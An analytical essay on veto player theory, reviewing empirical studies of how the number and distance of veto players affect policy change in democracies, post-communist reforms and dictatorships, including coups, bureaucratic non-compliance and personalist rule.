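The model also assumes that the ruler knows what each policy does. If the ruler is mistaken, policy can change when the ruler's beliefs are corrected, even if the ruler's values stay the same. Suppose the ruler believes that every coin of subsidy lowers the price of bread by a coin, but merchants keep half the subsidy. On learning this, the ruler may double the subsidy or abolish it, while still wanting the same price for bread.

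A ruler's ignorance can also keep a policy in place. If officials are afraid to report that bread still costs 65, the ruler will think the subsidy has worked and leave it alone. Outsiders will find it hard to tell this ruler from one who is satisfied with the actual result. The ruler's preferred *policy* may then last for years only because nobody has corrected a mistake about its effects.

Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that others carry out the ruler's orders. Suppose the ruler wants to raise the tax rate from 50 to 80, but the tax collectors want 60 and can refuse to collect a new rate. They would accept anything up to 70, which is as far from 60 as the present rate is. A ruler who knows this will order 70 and get it. The country has one veto player under its constitution but two in practice, and its core runs from 60 to 80.

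Tax collectors may be able to change policy as well as block changes, because the old rate also needs somebody to collect it. If they can collect at 40 instead of the old rate of 50, they can change policy without the ruler's consent. That consent is then neither sufficient nor necessary for a change, so the ruler does not rule alone.

Tsebelis says that a single decision maker's policies reflect that person's ideal point "by definition", which makes the theory hard to test on actual dictators. If we infer what a ruler wants from what the ruler does, the claim can never be wrong. A tax rate of 70 might mean that the ruler wants 70, or that the ruler wants 80 but the collectors won't go above 70. To tell which, we would need evidence of the ruler's preferences other than the policies themselves, such as private letters or orders that subordinates failed to carry out.

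## How well does the theory predict what governments do?

Democracies offer better tests than dictatorships, because parties publish what they want before they take office and parliaments publish the laws they pass. Researchers can therefore estimate how far apart the veto players' positions are without inferring this from the policies being studied.

Tsebelis tested the theory in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*. He examined 75 significant laws on working time and working conditions that 15 West European countries passed between 1981 and 1991. He placed the parties on a left–right scale, relying mainly on expert judgements, and then measured each government's *ideological range*, the distance between its two most extreme veto players.

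Governments with a wider range passed fewer of these laws. Ganghof puts the difference between the most divided government and a single-party one at about one law, which is not negligible when the average country passed five in a decade. But he also points out that the relationship is no longer statistically significant without four governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of them were in office for a very long time, which gave them more time to pass laws.

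Budgets provide more data, since every government has to pass them regularly. *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) reviews the studies that use them. Tsebelis and Eric Chang examined 19 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 1973 to 1990, and found fewer budgetary changes where the veto players were further apart. Other researchers found that countries with many veto players tended to keep their existing deficit, whether it was high or low. This fits the theory well, since the theory predicts only that policies will last, not what they will be.

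Budgets also persist for reasons other than veto players. Beck and Mozdzen (2019) tested several explanations of fiscal policy in developed economies against each other. They found especially strong support for path dependence, the tendency of past decisions to shape later ones, and only partial support for veto player theory.

Studies of laws and treaties have had mixed results. Becher found that veto players limited what ministers could do in labour market reforms in 20 democracies between 1973 and 2000. Conley and Bekafigo found that ideological range had only a marginal effect on the number of significant bills in Ireland between 1949 and 2000. Boockmann looked at whether 17 democracies ratified 52 conventions of the International Labour Organization and found no support for the theory.

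### Thirteen countries over twenty years

Angelova and colleagues built a much larger dataset. Their assistants read more than 1,000 country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit, a business information service, and over 200 by the OECD. They recorded about 5,600 measures that 13 West European countries introduced between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s to reform social, labour, economic and tax policy. They counted only concrete measures, such as a five-day waiting period for unemployment benefit, and left out general statements, such as that the government had begun to fight unemployment.

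The researchers then counted the measures for each country in each year, which gave them 291 country-years averaging nearly 18 measures each. They used election manifestos to place the parties on a left–right scale for economic and social policy. To estimate the status quo, they averaged the positions of the governments of the previous four years, giving larger parties more weight. The distance between this average and the new government's position measures how much policy change the new government is likely to want.

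Across all cabinets, the estimated effect of ideological range was close to zero, and its sign depended on which other factors the researchers controlled for. They found an effect only when they looked separately at *minimal winning* cabinets, which have a majority in parliament but would lose it if any party left. In these cabinets, the predicted number of measures fell from about 21 to 14 a year as the range rose from its lowest to its highest value.

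| What changes | Predicted effect on measures per year |
|---|---|
| The economy shrinks over the year | 3.4 more |
| The government's distance from its predecessors goes from low to high | 4.4 more |
| The range of a minimal winning cabinet goes from low to high | 5.6 fewer |
| The range of any other cabinet goes from low to high | no clear effect |

The table's "low" and "high" values exclude the most extreme 5% of cases at each end, so the fall of 5.6 is smaller than the fall from 21 to 14. Either way, a deeply divided coalition passes about a third fewer measures than a united government. That is a large effect, but it explains little of the overall variation. Adding ideological range and cabinet type to a model based only on the economy and the change of government raised its fit from 0.30 to 0.31, on a scale from 0 to 1.

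The main estimates compare each country with itself over time. They show that a country passed fewer reforms when its coalition was more divided, but they do not show whether Italy passed fewer than Britain because it had more veto players. They therefore barely test the grouping of countries by their veto players, which was one of the theory's main attractions.

The number of measures passed is also only a rough guide to how far policy moved. Each of the many measures in the Hartz reforms of the German labour market, from 2002 to 2005, counted as one, as did each minor change elsewhere. A divided coalition that passed many small measures would look more capable of change than a united government that passed a few drastic ones, although the theory predicts the opposite.

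### Whose consent does a cabinet need?

Veto player theory applies most clearly to minimal winning cabinets, because the consent of every governing party is necessary and sufficient for a majority. In a parliament of 100 seats, parties with 40 and 15 seats form such a cabinet. If a party with 10 seats joins them, the cabinet becomes *oversized*, and the first two can pass a law without the third. If the party with 40 seats governs alone, it forms a *minority* government and needs at least 11 opposition votes to pass a law when everyone votes.

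The usual measure of ideological range includes every party in the cabinet and no others. It therefore counts the party with 10 seats as a veto player, though that party may not have a veto, and leaves out opposition parties that may be able to defeat a minority government's bills.

Tsebelis defends this way of counting. A surplus party can still resign, and he argues that there must have been some political reason to include it. Minority governments, he says, usually occupy the centre and can pass a bill with support from either the left or the right. They also have procedural powers that let them impose their will on parliament most of the time.

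Kaare Strøm doubts the first argument. A small party with extreme views has few other coalitions to join, so its threat to resign may not be credible. If it does resign, the remaining parties still have their majority. The second argument assumes that opposition parties judge a bill only on its merits. They may prefer to let a government fail, because voters tend to credit the government with any success.

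Ganghof expresses this as a *sacrifice ratio*, the distance from a party's ideal point to the furthest policy it will accept, divided by the distance from that point to the status quo. In Tsebelis's model the ratio is always 1. If the current tax rate is 60, an opposition party that wants 50 but has a ratio of 0.6 would accept only rates between 44 and 56. A small governing party that also wants 50 but wants to keep its ministries might have a ratio of 1.2 and accept rates up to 62, even though it prefers 60 to 62. The same preferences can therefore produce a strong veto in opposition and a weak one in government.

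The evidence favours the critics. Tsebelis's own study of labour laws found that the effect of ideological range was statistically significant only in minimal winning cabinets. Angelova and colleagues later found the same pattern in new data. Their result is more convincing because the earlier study had already distinguished these cabinets from others, so they did not have to invent the distinction to defend the theory. They also report that Curini and Zucchini, who studied votes in the Italian Chamber of Deputies, obtained considerably better predictions when they counted the opposition parties that supported a minority government as veto players.

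It is harder to decide whether courts and upper chambers count as veto players. Tsebelis argues that judges are usually absorbed, meaning they add no further constraint on policy, because the parties that appoint them choose people whose positions they know. Ganghof gives a counterexample from German tax law. Parties and judges agreed that all kinds of income should be taxed equally. But the parties also cared about revenue, growth and votes, so they almost always made exceptions, while the Constitutional Court considered only what it could defend in law. The court therefore became a crucial veto player even though it shared the parties' basic aim.

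The effect of a formal veto may be hard to detect in the data, even when every researcher counts it, because parties take the veto into account when they form a government. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) found that coalitions are more likely to form if they control a restrictive veto institution, such as an upper chamber that can reject laws outright, and that countries are more likely to weaken or abolish such an institution if the governing parties don't consistently control it. An upper chamber may therefore seem to block little because the parties it would have blocked rarely try to govern without controlling it.

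### What do the parties want?

A party's manifesto may say that it wants growth and a fairer distribution of income, but applying the theory requires knowing which corporate tax rate the party would accept. To infer that rate from the party's goals, researchers must know what the party believes a tax rate will do. Ganghof regards the lack of such information as the main weakness of the statistical tests.

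Tsebelis used the example of the American tax reform of 1986, which put pressure on other rich countries to lower their own rates. Hallerberg and Basinger found that countries with more than one veto player cut their rates less, and Tsebelis took this as support for his theory. He noted that the Labour governments of Australia and New Zealand made cuts comparable to Margaret Thatcher's in Britain, and concluded that once they had decided to cut taxes, it no longer mattered that they were on the left.

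Ganghof argues that parties that disliked tax cuts for the rich made them because their finance ministers had come to believe that high rates would no longer achieve what they wanted. If the American reform changed minds in both left-wing and right-wing governments, it probably also brought the veto players within each country closer together, and their number should then have made little difference. Ganghof says that his own research on the period confirms this. He adds that Australia had a second veto player because its Senate can reject tax bills, contrary to what Tsebelis and Jeannette Money had written.

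A researcher who is flexible about what counts as a veto player can also make almost any outcome fit the theory. When Giuliano Bonoli studied pension reform, he found that the British government had made significant concessions although it should have been able to act alone. He explained them by treating different parts of the executive as separate veto players. Ganghof suggests that the government may simply have realised that its original plan would be too expensive or lose too many votes. Published indices include anything from two to ten types of veto player and rank countries differently. With so many indices to choose from, a researcher is likely to find one that correlates with whatever they want to explain.

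Ganghof therefore doubts that Tsebelis's study of labour laws could have refuted the theory. If ideological range had made no difference, most readers would have blamed the crude left–right scale. He suggests treating the theory as a framework that yields testable claims only after we add assumptions about what particular parties want. Later research partly supports him. When ideological range failed to predict reforms across all cabinets, Angelova and colleagues questioned the rule for counting veto players and kept the rest of the theory. However, their narrower claim about minimal winning cabinets is still a prediction that another dataset could contradict.

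### Can another veto speed up reform?

Among countries that left communism after 1989, those with more veto players generally moved further from the communist system over time. Many people had expected divided governments there to reform slowly, and Poland's early difficulties with privatisation seemed to prove them right.

Gehlbach and Malesky (2007), in *The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform*, explain how this could happen. Suppose policy is at 20 on a scale from 0 (state socialism) to 100 (a market economy), and the only veto player is a president who wants 40. Policy moves to 40. Suppose instead that policy is still at 20 when a new constitution also gives parliament a veto, along with the sole right to make proposals, and that parliament wants 70. The president prefers anything between 20 and 60 to the present policy, so parliament can propose a policy just short of 60, which makes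 the reform almost twice as large as with one veto player.

This is consistent with Tsebelis's result that adding a veto player can never enlarge the winset. The winset runs from 20 to 60 in both cases, but a different player chooses from it in each. Parliament needs its veto as well as its power to propose, because without the veto the president would ignore its proposal and set policy at 40.

The argument works only if all the veto players want to move policy in the same direction, and the new one wants more change and controls the agenda. If policy is already at 50, the president wants to move it back to 40 and parliament wants to move it on to 70, so they block each other and it stays at 50. A president ruling alone would have moved it back to 40.

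Gehlbach and Malesky therefore expected additional veto players to speed up reform at first and slow it down later. They tested this on 282 yearly observations from 24 countries, using the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development's ratings of economic reform, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The average yearly change was 3.8 points. To measure veto players, they used the economist Witold Henisz's index, which counts institutions outside the executive's control and accounts for which parties hold them.

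Near the bottom of the scale, an increase of one standard deviation on Henisz's measure (a fairly typical difference between observations) was associated with about two extra points of change a year, half the average. The effect became negative at a rating between 43 and 51, depending on the other factors included. At a rating of 80, the estimates imply between 1 and 1.6 points less change a year.

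The turning point also came later for reforms that few people opposed. Additional veto players were associated with more change up to a rating of about 83 for the privatisation of shops and other small businesses, and up to about 72 for trade. For banking and the reform of large enterprises, where more people stood to lose, the turning point was between 40 and 45. But price liberalisation, which was also widely accepted, had no such turning point, and neither did large-scale privatisation or competition policy.

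These results fit the argument but don't show that agenda control was responsible. Gehlbach and Malesky did not measure what each veto player wanted or who made the proposals. They assumed that most politicians agreed on the direction of reform while the old system was largely intact, and that this agreement later broke down. Some other factor could have produced a similar pattern by making the early reformers both more pluralistic and more eager for markets, although the researchers controlled for several such factors, including democracy, initial wealth and distance from Western Europe.

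The published version, *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform* (2010), gives a different explanation, in which veto players encourage reform by weakening special interests that prefer an inefficient outcome. This resembles Hellman's earlier argument in *Winners Take All* that the main obstacle to reform in these countries was the people who had gained from its first stage. They profited from a half-reformed economy, for example by exploiting its remaining market distortions, and tried to stop reform there. Such a group needs to win over only the ruler when one person makes every decision, but it may have to win over more veto players when several share the decision.

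But a group that wants to *block* a change needs only one veto player on its side. Ellen Immergut's study of health policy in France, Switzerland and the United States found that vetoes gave interest groups opportunities to stop reform. So whether more vetoes weaken special interests depends partly on whether these groups need a new law or can profit from the existing one.

Gehlbach and Malesky predict in both versions of their argument that several veto players can promote reform and then make it harder to reverse. In the published version, they show formally that reversals are less likely, and they find support for the argument in the post-communist record. A country could then be good at both changing its policies and keeping them, provided its veto players agree on the direction of change at the right moment.

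### Reforms that failed

Most of these studies count only reforms that governments adopted, so a country where nobody proposed anything looks the same as one where every proposal failed. *How Reform Happens*, a working paper by Djankov, Glaeser and Shleifer (2026), also includes failures. It covers 3,590 attempts to change business regulation in 189 countries between 2005 and 2022, and records which branch of government made each proposal and which, if any, stopped it. Seventy-one per cent succeeded, counting a reform that passed after several attempts as one success.

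About six technological reforms, such as letting firms file their taxes online under existing law, succeeded for every one that failed. For reforms that needed a new law, the ratio was about two to one. Administrative reforms did no better than laws, even though they need only a decree or an internal order. The evidence that more vetoes mean less change therefore seems mixed. Online forms also differ in that few people lose from them, which may help them succeed.

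The study also shows that much blocking takes place inside governments that look united from outside, which a count of parties and chambers does not capture. Of 119 administrative reforms of tax payment that failed, the executive stopped 115. Typically, the finance ministry proposed a simpler procedure and an independent tax authority did not carry it out. In the poorer half of countries, the executive stopped 16 per cent of its own proposed reforms, compared with 3 per cent in the richer half.

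Richer countries attempted more reforms and completed 84 per cent of them, while poorer countries completed 51 per cent. Djankov and colleagues suggest that richer countries may be better at compensating people who lose from a reform. Their model allows such payments, which Tsebelis excludes. In the model, each institution is more likely to reject a reform that leaves more people worse off, so a reformer who faces more vetoes has a reason to compensate more of the losers.

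Suppose each veto player has a 10 per cent chance of rejecting a reform, independently of the others. The reform succeeds 90 per cent of the time with one veto player and 73 per cent of the time with three. But if facing three leads the reformer to compensate enough losers to cut each player's chance of rejection to 3 per cent, the reform succeeds 91 per cent of the time. More veto players can therefore make success slightly more likely, but only if compensation is cheap. The paper acknowledges that it cannot separate the ability to compensate losers from other advantages that make reform easier in rich countries.

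### Number, distance and the demand for change

The number of veto players alone is a poor guide to how much a government will change policy. An additional veto player was sometimes associated with more reform and sometimes with less, depending on what that player wanted and whether everyone already agreed on the direction. In Tsebelis's theory, the players' positions matter more than their number, so this is mainly evidence against the simple indices that researchers use in place of the theory.

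The evidence on the distance between veto players is better. Budgets changed less where they were further apart, and minimal winning cabinets passed about a third fewer measures when they were deeply divided. The theory predicts best where we know whose consent is necessary. This is encouraging for its logic but limits its practical use, because in many governments that is the hardest thing to find out.

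The demand for change matters about as much as the obstacles to it. Governments passed more reforms when the economy was shrinking and when their views differed from those of their predecessors. Angelova and colleagues warn against treating this as a refutation of veto player theory, because these conditions affect whether governments want to act, while veto players affect whether they can.

A sole ruler has an ideological range of zero, which in these estimates is associated with the most reform. But the estimates are based on parties that had to win elections and could lose office. Part of that reform also followed a change of government, which may not happen for decades under a sole ruler.

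## Do dictators whom nobody can block change policy more?

Dictators are an imperfect test of what happens when one person can change any policy, because most of them need somebody's consent even though they don't have to win elections. Researchers have also measured economic growth under dictators far more often than policy. The evidence suggests that replacing a ruler matters more where institutions are weak, but it doesn't show that unchecked rulers change policy more often while they remain in office.

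Köker (2019) notes in *Why dictators veto* that general models of political institutions usually treat the dictator as the only veto player. But Tsebelis argues in his 2002 book that a closer look at a dictatorship may reveal several veto players, as it would in a democracy.

Frantz and Ezrow (2011), in *The Politics of Dictatorship*, look for veto players among the elite whose support keeps the dictator in power, such as the members of a junta or a party's politburo. They treat the dictator as an individual veto player and this elite as a collective one. The elite can stop a reform by voting it down, removing the dictator, or not carrying it out.

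A count of formal institutions misses many of the constraints on dictators. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compares economic growth under different kinds of autocracy. One of its measures is Henisz's index of veto players, on which three-quarters of its yearly observations of autocracies score zero. Yet many of these countries' rulers had colleagues who could overthrow them, and all had officials who could ignore their orders.

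### Voting a reform down

A politburo, junta or royal council can stop a reform by refusing to approve it. Boix and Svolik (2009) point out that dictatorships often keep a small body of this kind even when they have no parties or legislature. In Chile under Augusto Pinochet, the junta's four members commanded the army, navy, air force and police. Laws needed their unanimous agreement, so each member had a veto even though Pinochet was head of state.

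This veto is secure only if the people who hold it are secure in their posts. In 1978 Pinochet and the other commanders dismissed the head of the air force, Gustavo Leigh, who had opposed Pinochet's growing power. Under majority voting, a ruler may need to replace only a few people. If five members of a council of nine oppose a tax rise, replacing one of them with a supporter is enough to pass it. A ruler who can choose all nine will probably choose people who want the same things, and their votes then make no difference because of absorption.

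Frantz and Ezrow argue that a strong party or a professional army makes such replacements harder, because its members usually have to rise through the ranks. In East Germany, Walter Ulbricht tried to increase his power by purging the ruling party, but opposition from other members limited his success. A ruler without such an organisation can give the posts to friends and relatives.

Legislatures in dictatorships are usually weaker than juntas, though they aren't always powerless. According to Köker, budget bills often change a good deal in the legislature, but there is no evidence that members knowingly pass laws the president opposes. In December 2016 Vladimir Putin vetoed a bill for the first time in more than four years. Köker attributes this gap to loyal officials and legislators, who normally stop or amend an unwelcome bill before it reaches the president. Members may therefore settle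 details the president has left open, but be unable to block anything he cares about.

### Removing the reformer

People who have no vote on a reform may still be able to remove the ruler who wants it. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means after the Second World War. Government insiders removed 205 of them, or 68 per cent, while popular uprisings removed 32. The count leaves out rulers who died naturally or left office under the regime's own rules, so the share of all dictators overthrown by insiders is lower.

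Insiders sometimes remove a ruler because of his policies. According to Frantz and Ezrow, Argentina's junta overthrew the military regime's leader, Roberto Viola, in 1981 because he had opened talks with union leaders and brought civilians into the cabinet. In Thailand, elites who disliked Prime Minister Tanin Kraivixien's economic policies forced him to resign in 1977. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, after his reorganisations threatened many party officials' posts.

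A coup may have little to do with policy. Yakubu Gowon's colleagues in Nigeria overthrew him in 1975 because they thought him indecisive and he no longer consulted them. Svolik's count shows that insiders were the greatest danger to most of the rulers it covers, but not how often insiders used their power to stop a reform.

The threat of removal can also stop a reform even if no coup happens. Suppose a ruler wants a tax rate of 80 and the present rate is 50. The ruler gains one unit for each point the rate moves towards 80, and would lose 200 units by losing office. If raising the rate to 80 adds 20 percentage points to the risk of a coup, the ruler gains 30 units but expects to lose 40, so the change isn't worthwhile. Raising it to 60 would be worthwhile if that added only 2 percentage points to the risk, because the ruler would gain 10 units and expect to lose 4. An outside observer might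 then think the ruler was just cautious, because nobody had visibly vetoed the larger rise.

An elite can remove a ruler more easily if it can act together and controls troops. Officers in a military regime have both an organisation and troops. Party officials have an organisation but usually no troops. When a ruler governs through neither a party nor a professional army, his supporters often compete for his favour, which makes it hard for them to unite against him. Frantz and Ezrow therefore expect military rulers to be the easiest to remove and rulers of this last kind the hardest.

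### Leaving the order undone

A ruler who controls the council and is safe from a coup still needs people to collect taxes, run the courts and police the streets. These people can stop a reform by doing nothing, as the tax authorities did in many of the failed reforms that Djankov and colleagues recorded. In China in 1898, many provincial officials ignored the Guangxu Emperor's reform edicts before a palace coup ended the reforms.

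Unlike a coup, this kind of disobedience doesn't need a plot. Ten thousand officials may each ignore an order because it means more work, and together they can defeat a reform that none of them could have vetoed. Their power depends on how many people the reform requires, whether the ruler can see what they are doing, and whether anyone else could do their jobs. Abolishing a tax is easier than collecting a new one because it mostly requires officials to stop doing something.

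Officials may also fail to carry out an order they are willing to obey. The policy then doesn't change in practice, though this isn't strictly a veto because nobody has withheld consent. Blattman and colleagues cite research suggesting that rulers who concentrate power in their own hands prefer loyal subordinates to competent ones. Such a ruler may face fewer hostile votes and plots, but also be less able to carry out a complicated reform. Blattman and colleagues find some indirect support for this. When they use Henisz's index, the autocracies with the fewest formal checks have weaker state capacity and collect less tax relative to national income.

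### How personal is a dictatorship?

Political scientists call a dictatorship *personalist* when one person, or a small group around that person, controls appointments, the security services and policy. Personalist rule isn't the same as harsh rule. Blattman and colleagues describe the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao as full autocracies with relatively strong institutions. Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Venezuela under Hugo Chávez kept more democratic features but concentrated power in one person.

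Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz have produced two of the most widely used measures. Their older one assigns each regime to a category: personalist, military, dominant-party, monarchic, or a mixture. The newer one gives every ruler a score between 0 and 1 for each year, based on eight yes-or-no questions:

- Does the ruler personally control the security services?
- Has the ruler created a paramilitary force outside the army's chain of command?
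- Does the ruler promote officers for their loyalty?
- Does the ruler imprison or kill officers without a reasonably fair trial?
- Has the ruler created a new political party?
- Does the ruler control appointments to high office?
- Does the party's executive committee simply approve the ruler's choices?
- Does the ruler choose the party's leaders?

A statistical model combines the answers, giving more weight to the questions that best distinguish one ruler from another. The questions cover some elite vetoes better than others. A ruler who chooses the party's leaders has little to fear from their votes, and a ruler with a private army is harder to remove. None of the questions covers whether officials carry out the ruler's orders. A high score therefore does not show that the ruler can change any policy at will.

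Other researchers measure the same idea differently. Jennifer Gandhi and Jane Sumner's index of power consolidation is based on indicators such as how many offices the ruler holds and whether the ruler's relatives hold other offices. Polity, a dataset of political regimes, includes a rating of the constraints on the executive. V-Dem, a project that surveys country experts, has an index of how far power is concentrated in the executive.

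These measures often disagree. Blattman and colleagues compared six of them, including Henisz's index, and found that most pairs correlated at around 0.2, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The measures broadly agree that Pinochet's regime was personalist, even though he shared lawmaking with a junta, but they disagree about Mao's China and about Iran under both the Shah and the ayatollahs. Any result that depends on one measure therefore deserves some suspicion.

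Frantz and Ezrow predict how stable policy will be under personalist, military and single-party dictatorships. Personalist rulers can choose supporters who share their ideal point and remove those who resist, so the elite's veto rarely blocks anything. Military and single-party rulers can remove a few opponents but not the whole leadership. Frantz and Ezrow therefore expect large policy changes to be most likely under personalist rule.

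### What changes when a ruler dies?

If one person's preferences determine policy, replacing that person should make more difference than replacing a leader whom others can block. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tested a version of this idea with data on economic growth. They studied leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, because the timing of these deaths should have nothing to do with the economy. Comparing growth before and after every change of leader could mislead, since a recession may bring down a government and then end for unrelated reasons.

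They found 57 usable deaths among 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. For each one, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with that in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. They then checked whether the difference was unusually large for that country.

The average change in growth was almost exactly zero, which can happen even if leaders matter a great deal. If growth rises by 4 percentage points after one death and falls by 4 after another, the two changes cancel out. Jones and Olken therefore looked at the spread of the changes and found that their variance was 31 per cent higher than ordinary fluctuations would have produced. When they repeated the test with false dates five or six years before each death, they found nothing unusual.

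Jones and Olken estimate that a difference of one standard deviation in an autocrat's quality changes economic growth by 2.1 percentage points a year, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. Among autocrats, the effect was particularly strong in countries without political parties and absent in countries with them. It was also much stronger in countries without a legislature. We would expect this if parties and legislatures limit what a new ruler can do.

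However, these comparisons included only 22 democratic leaders, so they could have missed a moderate effect in democracies. Easterly and Pennings later found that leaders of non-democracies were no more likely than leaders of democracies to have a statistically significant effect on growth. Growth also tends to be more volatile in autocracies, which makes it easier to mistake a run of good or bad years for the ruler's work.

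Growth and policy can each change without the other, but sometimes they change together, as they did in Mozambique. Samora Machel established a one-party communist state there and nationalised private land. After he died in 1986, his successor, Joaquim Chissano, moved towards free markets and multi-party democracy. Growth averaged −7.7 per cent a year under Machel and 2.4 per cent afterwards. But Chissano also made peace with the country's insurgents, which would probably have helped the economy under almost any policy. Jones and Olken present Mozambique as one of their more dramatic examples, and in many of their other cases growth did not appear to change.

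They also looked for changes in policy and found them mainly in monetary policy. Inflation shifted after the deaths of autocrats but not after those of democratic leaders, and the broad money supply followed a similar pattern. The evidence for government budgets and trade policy was ambiguous at best. Inflation is a result, not a policy, although governments usually control it more than they control growth.

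The study's results fit the prediction that policy under a sole ruler depends on who the ruler is. They are much weaker evidence of how often a ruler changes course while in office, because all the changes the study measures follow a ruler's death.

### Slower growth, but no more reform

Blattman and colleagues compared democracies, personalist autocracies and *institutionalised* autocracies, in which a party, an army or a legislature limits the ruler. When they measured personalism by power consolidation, income grew between 1961 and 2010 by an average of 2.4 per cent a year in democracies, 2.31 per cent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37 per cent in personalist ones. They calculate that growing one percentage point faster for fifty years would leave a country 64 per cent richer.

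Poor countries may be more likely to get personalist rulers, so the researchers also compared each country with itself over time. They controlled for its income in each of the previous four years and for events that affected all countries in the same year. The table gives the estimated difference in income per head between personalist and institutionalised autocracies in the first year after a change of regime.

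| Measure of personalist rule | Estimated difference in income | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and Sumner's power consolidation | 1.0% lower | yes |
| Henisz's veto players | 0.9% lower | yes |
| Geddes, Wright and Frantz's categories | 0.6% lower | no |
| Geddes, Wright and Frantz's yearly score | 0.1% higher | no |
| Polity's executive constraints | 0.1% higher | no |
| V-Dem's concentration of power | 0.2% higher | no |

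Only two of the six measures show a clear penalty for personalist regimes. With those two, personalist regimes also do worse than democracies, while institutionalised autocracies do about as well as democracies on every measure. Blattman and colleagues therefore claim only that if autocracy harms growth, the harm is concentrated in personalist regimes. That seems fair, but the table gives little reason to be confident about the size of the effect. The study is a working paper and had not been peer reviewed as of its January 2026 revision.

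Even if it were well established that economies grow more slowly under personalist rulers, that wouldn't show that these rulers change policy more. When the researchers used power consolidation as their measure, personalist rule was associated with less private investment and made riots about 9 percentage points more likely in a given year. Riots can damage an economy even if no law changes. Investors may hold back because they fear that the ruler will change the rules, whether or not the rules actually change.

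Blattman and colleagues found no systematic relationship between personalist rule and an index of market reforms, the study's most direct evidence on policy. They found none for inflation crises or trade either. This counts against the idea that unchecked rulers are generally better at pushing through market reforms. Their policies could still be less stable, because moves towards and away from the market would cancel out in the average. A proper test of stability would measure the size of each change, whatever its direction.

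Frantz and Ezrow come closer to such a test by examining how easily different dictatorships make large policy changes. They report consistent links between a regime's institutions and its political outcomes across their tests, which also cover wars, intelligence failures and the survival of rulers. They warn that cause and effect are hard to separate, because rulers and elites keep trying to reshape the institutions.

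Personalist leaders dismissed more ministers than dominant-party leaders did, and did so more arbitrarily, according to *Dominant Party Rule, Elections, and Cabinet Instability in African Autocracies*, which covers 94 leaders in 37 countries between 1976 and 2010. But new ministers don't necessarily bring new policies. Frequent dismissals might even help keep policy the same, since few ministers would stay long enough to build support for an alternative.

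### Three regimes and one rent law

We can more easily tell whether a ruler was blocked if we know what the ruler wanted. Simison's *How regime adjectives affect policy in autocracies* follows rent policy through three military regimes. One governed Brazil from 1964 to 1985, and the other two governed Argentina from 1966 to 1973 and from 1976 to 1983. All three inherited emergency laws that froze rents and banned evictions, and all three said they wanted to abolish them.

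Soon after the 1976 coup, the Argentine regime passed a law that ended the rent freezes, made evictions easier and restricted future intervention by the executive. In Brazil, the executive drafted a similar law but had to send it to Congress, where legislators who were worried about elections and others who opposed the regime amended it. The Brazilian law took longer to pass and changed policy less than the Argentine one.

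The Argentine regime of 1966 concentrated the most power in its president, yet it failed to enact the law it wanted. It passed only partial measures in the face of popular protest, and soon had to reverse some of them. The regime of 1976 deliberately prevented one man from accumulating so much power, and its appointed legislature provided some check on the executive. But it also suppressed protest and the press more severely.

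Veto player theory explains the difference between Brazil and the Argentina of 1976 fairly well. The Argentine officers agreed about rents, so their vetoes over one another made little difference, while Brazil's legislators had reasons to want something else. The theory explains the failure of the 1966 regime less well. Concentrating power in the president removed some obstacles inside the government, but street protests remained a larger one. Although the protesters had no formal veto and were not part of the elite, they could make the policy too difficult to maintain.

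Simison doesn't have to infer what the regimes wanted from what they did, which is an advantage over most statistical studies. But her comparison covers only three regimes and one policy, so it can't show how common each outcome is. The regimes also differed in other ways that could have affected the outcomes.

### Rulers who left policy alone

Félix Houphouët-Boigny governed Côte d'Ivoire from 1960 to 1993 and said of his government, "There is only a number one: that's me". Yet some of his main policies hardly changed. For example, the country kept its currency, the CFA franc, at a fixed rate to the French franc throughout his rule. This doesn't contradict the theory, since a sole ruler may choose not to change policy, but we still need to ask why such rulers kept policies they could have changed.

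Perhaps these dictators were satisfied with existing policy. Houphouët-Boigny had long opposed devaluing the CFA franc, and the countries that used it devalued it in January 1994, about five weeks after his death. The timing suggests that his opposition had helped keep the old rate in place, although France and the other member countries also had a say.

Jones and Olken's results offer a broader test. A policy that lasted because the elite blocked change should usually survive the ruler's death, since most of the elite is still there, but a successor may well abandon a policy that lasted because the ruler liked it. Growth and inflation shifted after the deaths of autocrats, and the growth effects were larger where there were no parties. Both findings fit the ruler's preferences better than blocking by the elite, but the evidence is indirect because a new ruler may also replace the elite.

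A policy could also stay in place because officials are afraid to report bad news, as in the bread subsidy example. The economist Ronald Wintrobe calls this problem the "dictator's dilemma". Frantz and Ezrow expect it to be worst under personalist rule, where advisers depend entirely on the ruler. Blattman and colleagues also cite work by Vincent and Elinor Ostrom suggesting that a single decision maker may adapt less flexibly than several independent ones.

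If ignorance is the reason, policy should change once the ruler learns the truth. This seems to have happened in Iran. Ayatollah Khomeini refused for years to end the war with Iraq, which he described in strictly religious terms. He accepted a ceasefire in 1988, after his commanders reported that victory would take several more years and far more weapons.

Mao's agricultural policy is a counterexample. After the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, some Chinese provinces let households farm land for themselves. Harvests improved, and several of Mao's colleagues wanted to continue. Mao knew about the results but stopped the practice in 1962, and collective farming lasted until after his death in 1976. Ignorance can't explain why he kept the policy so long, although fear had certainly distorted the reports he received during the famine. It seems more likely that he valued collective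 farming for its own sake or feared that its failure would weaken his authority.

Other rulers may want a reform but fear that it would weaken their hold on power. Free trade might make a country richer, for example, but a ruler who rewards supporters with import licences would lose that way of rewarding them. If this explanation is right, such rulers will change a policy when keeping it becomes more dangerous to them than abandoning it. Sékou Touré, who ruled Guinea from 1958 to 1984, kept the economy under state control for most of that time and banned private trade in 1975. When market women rioted two years later, he allowed small traders to work again.

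When a ruler keeps a policy, it is hard to tell whether he is afraid to change it or satisfied with it, because a ruler who cares most about staying in power will prefer whatever policy helps him do so. To tell the difference, we would have to know whether he would still keep the policy if his position were completely safe. We can seldom learn this from historical rulers, since hardly any of them were completely safe.

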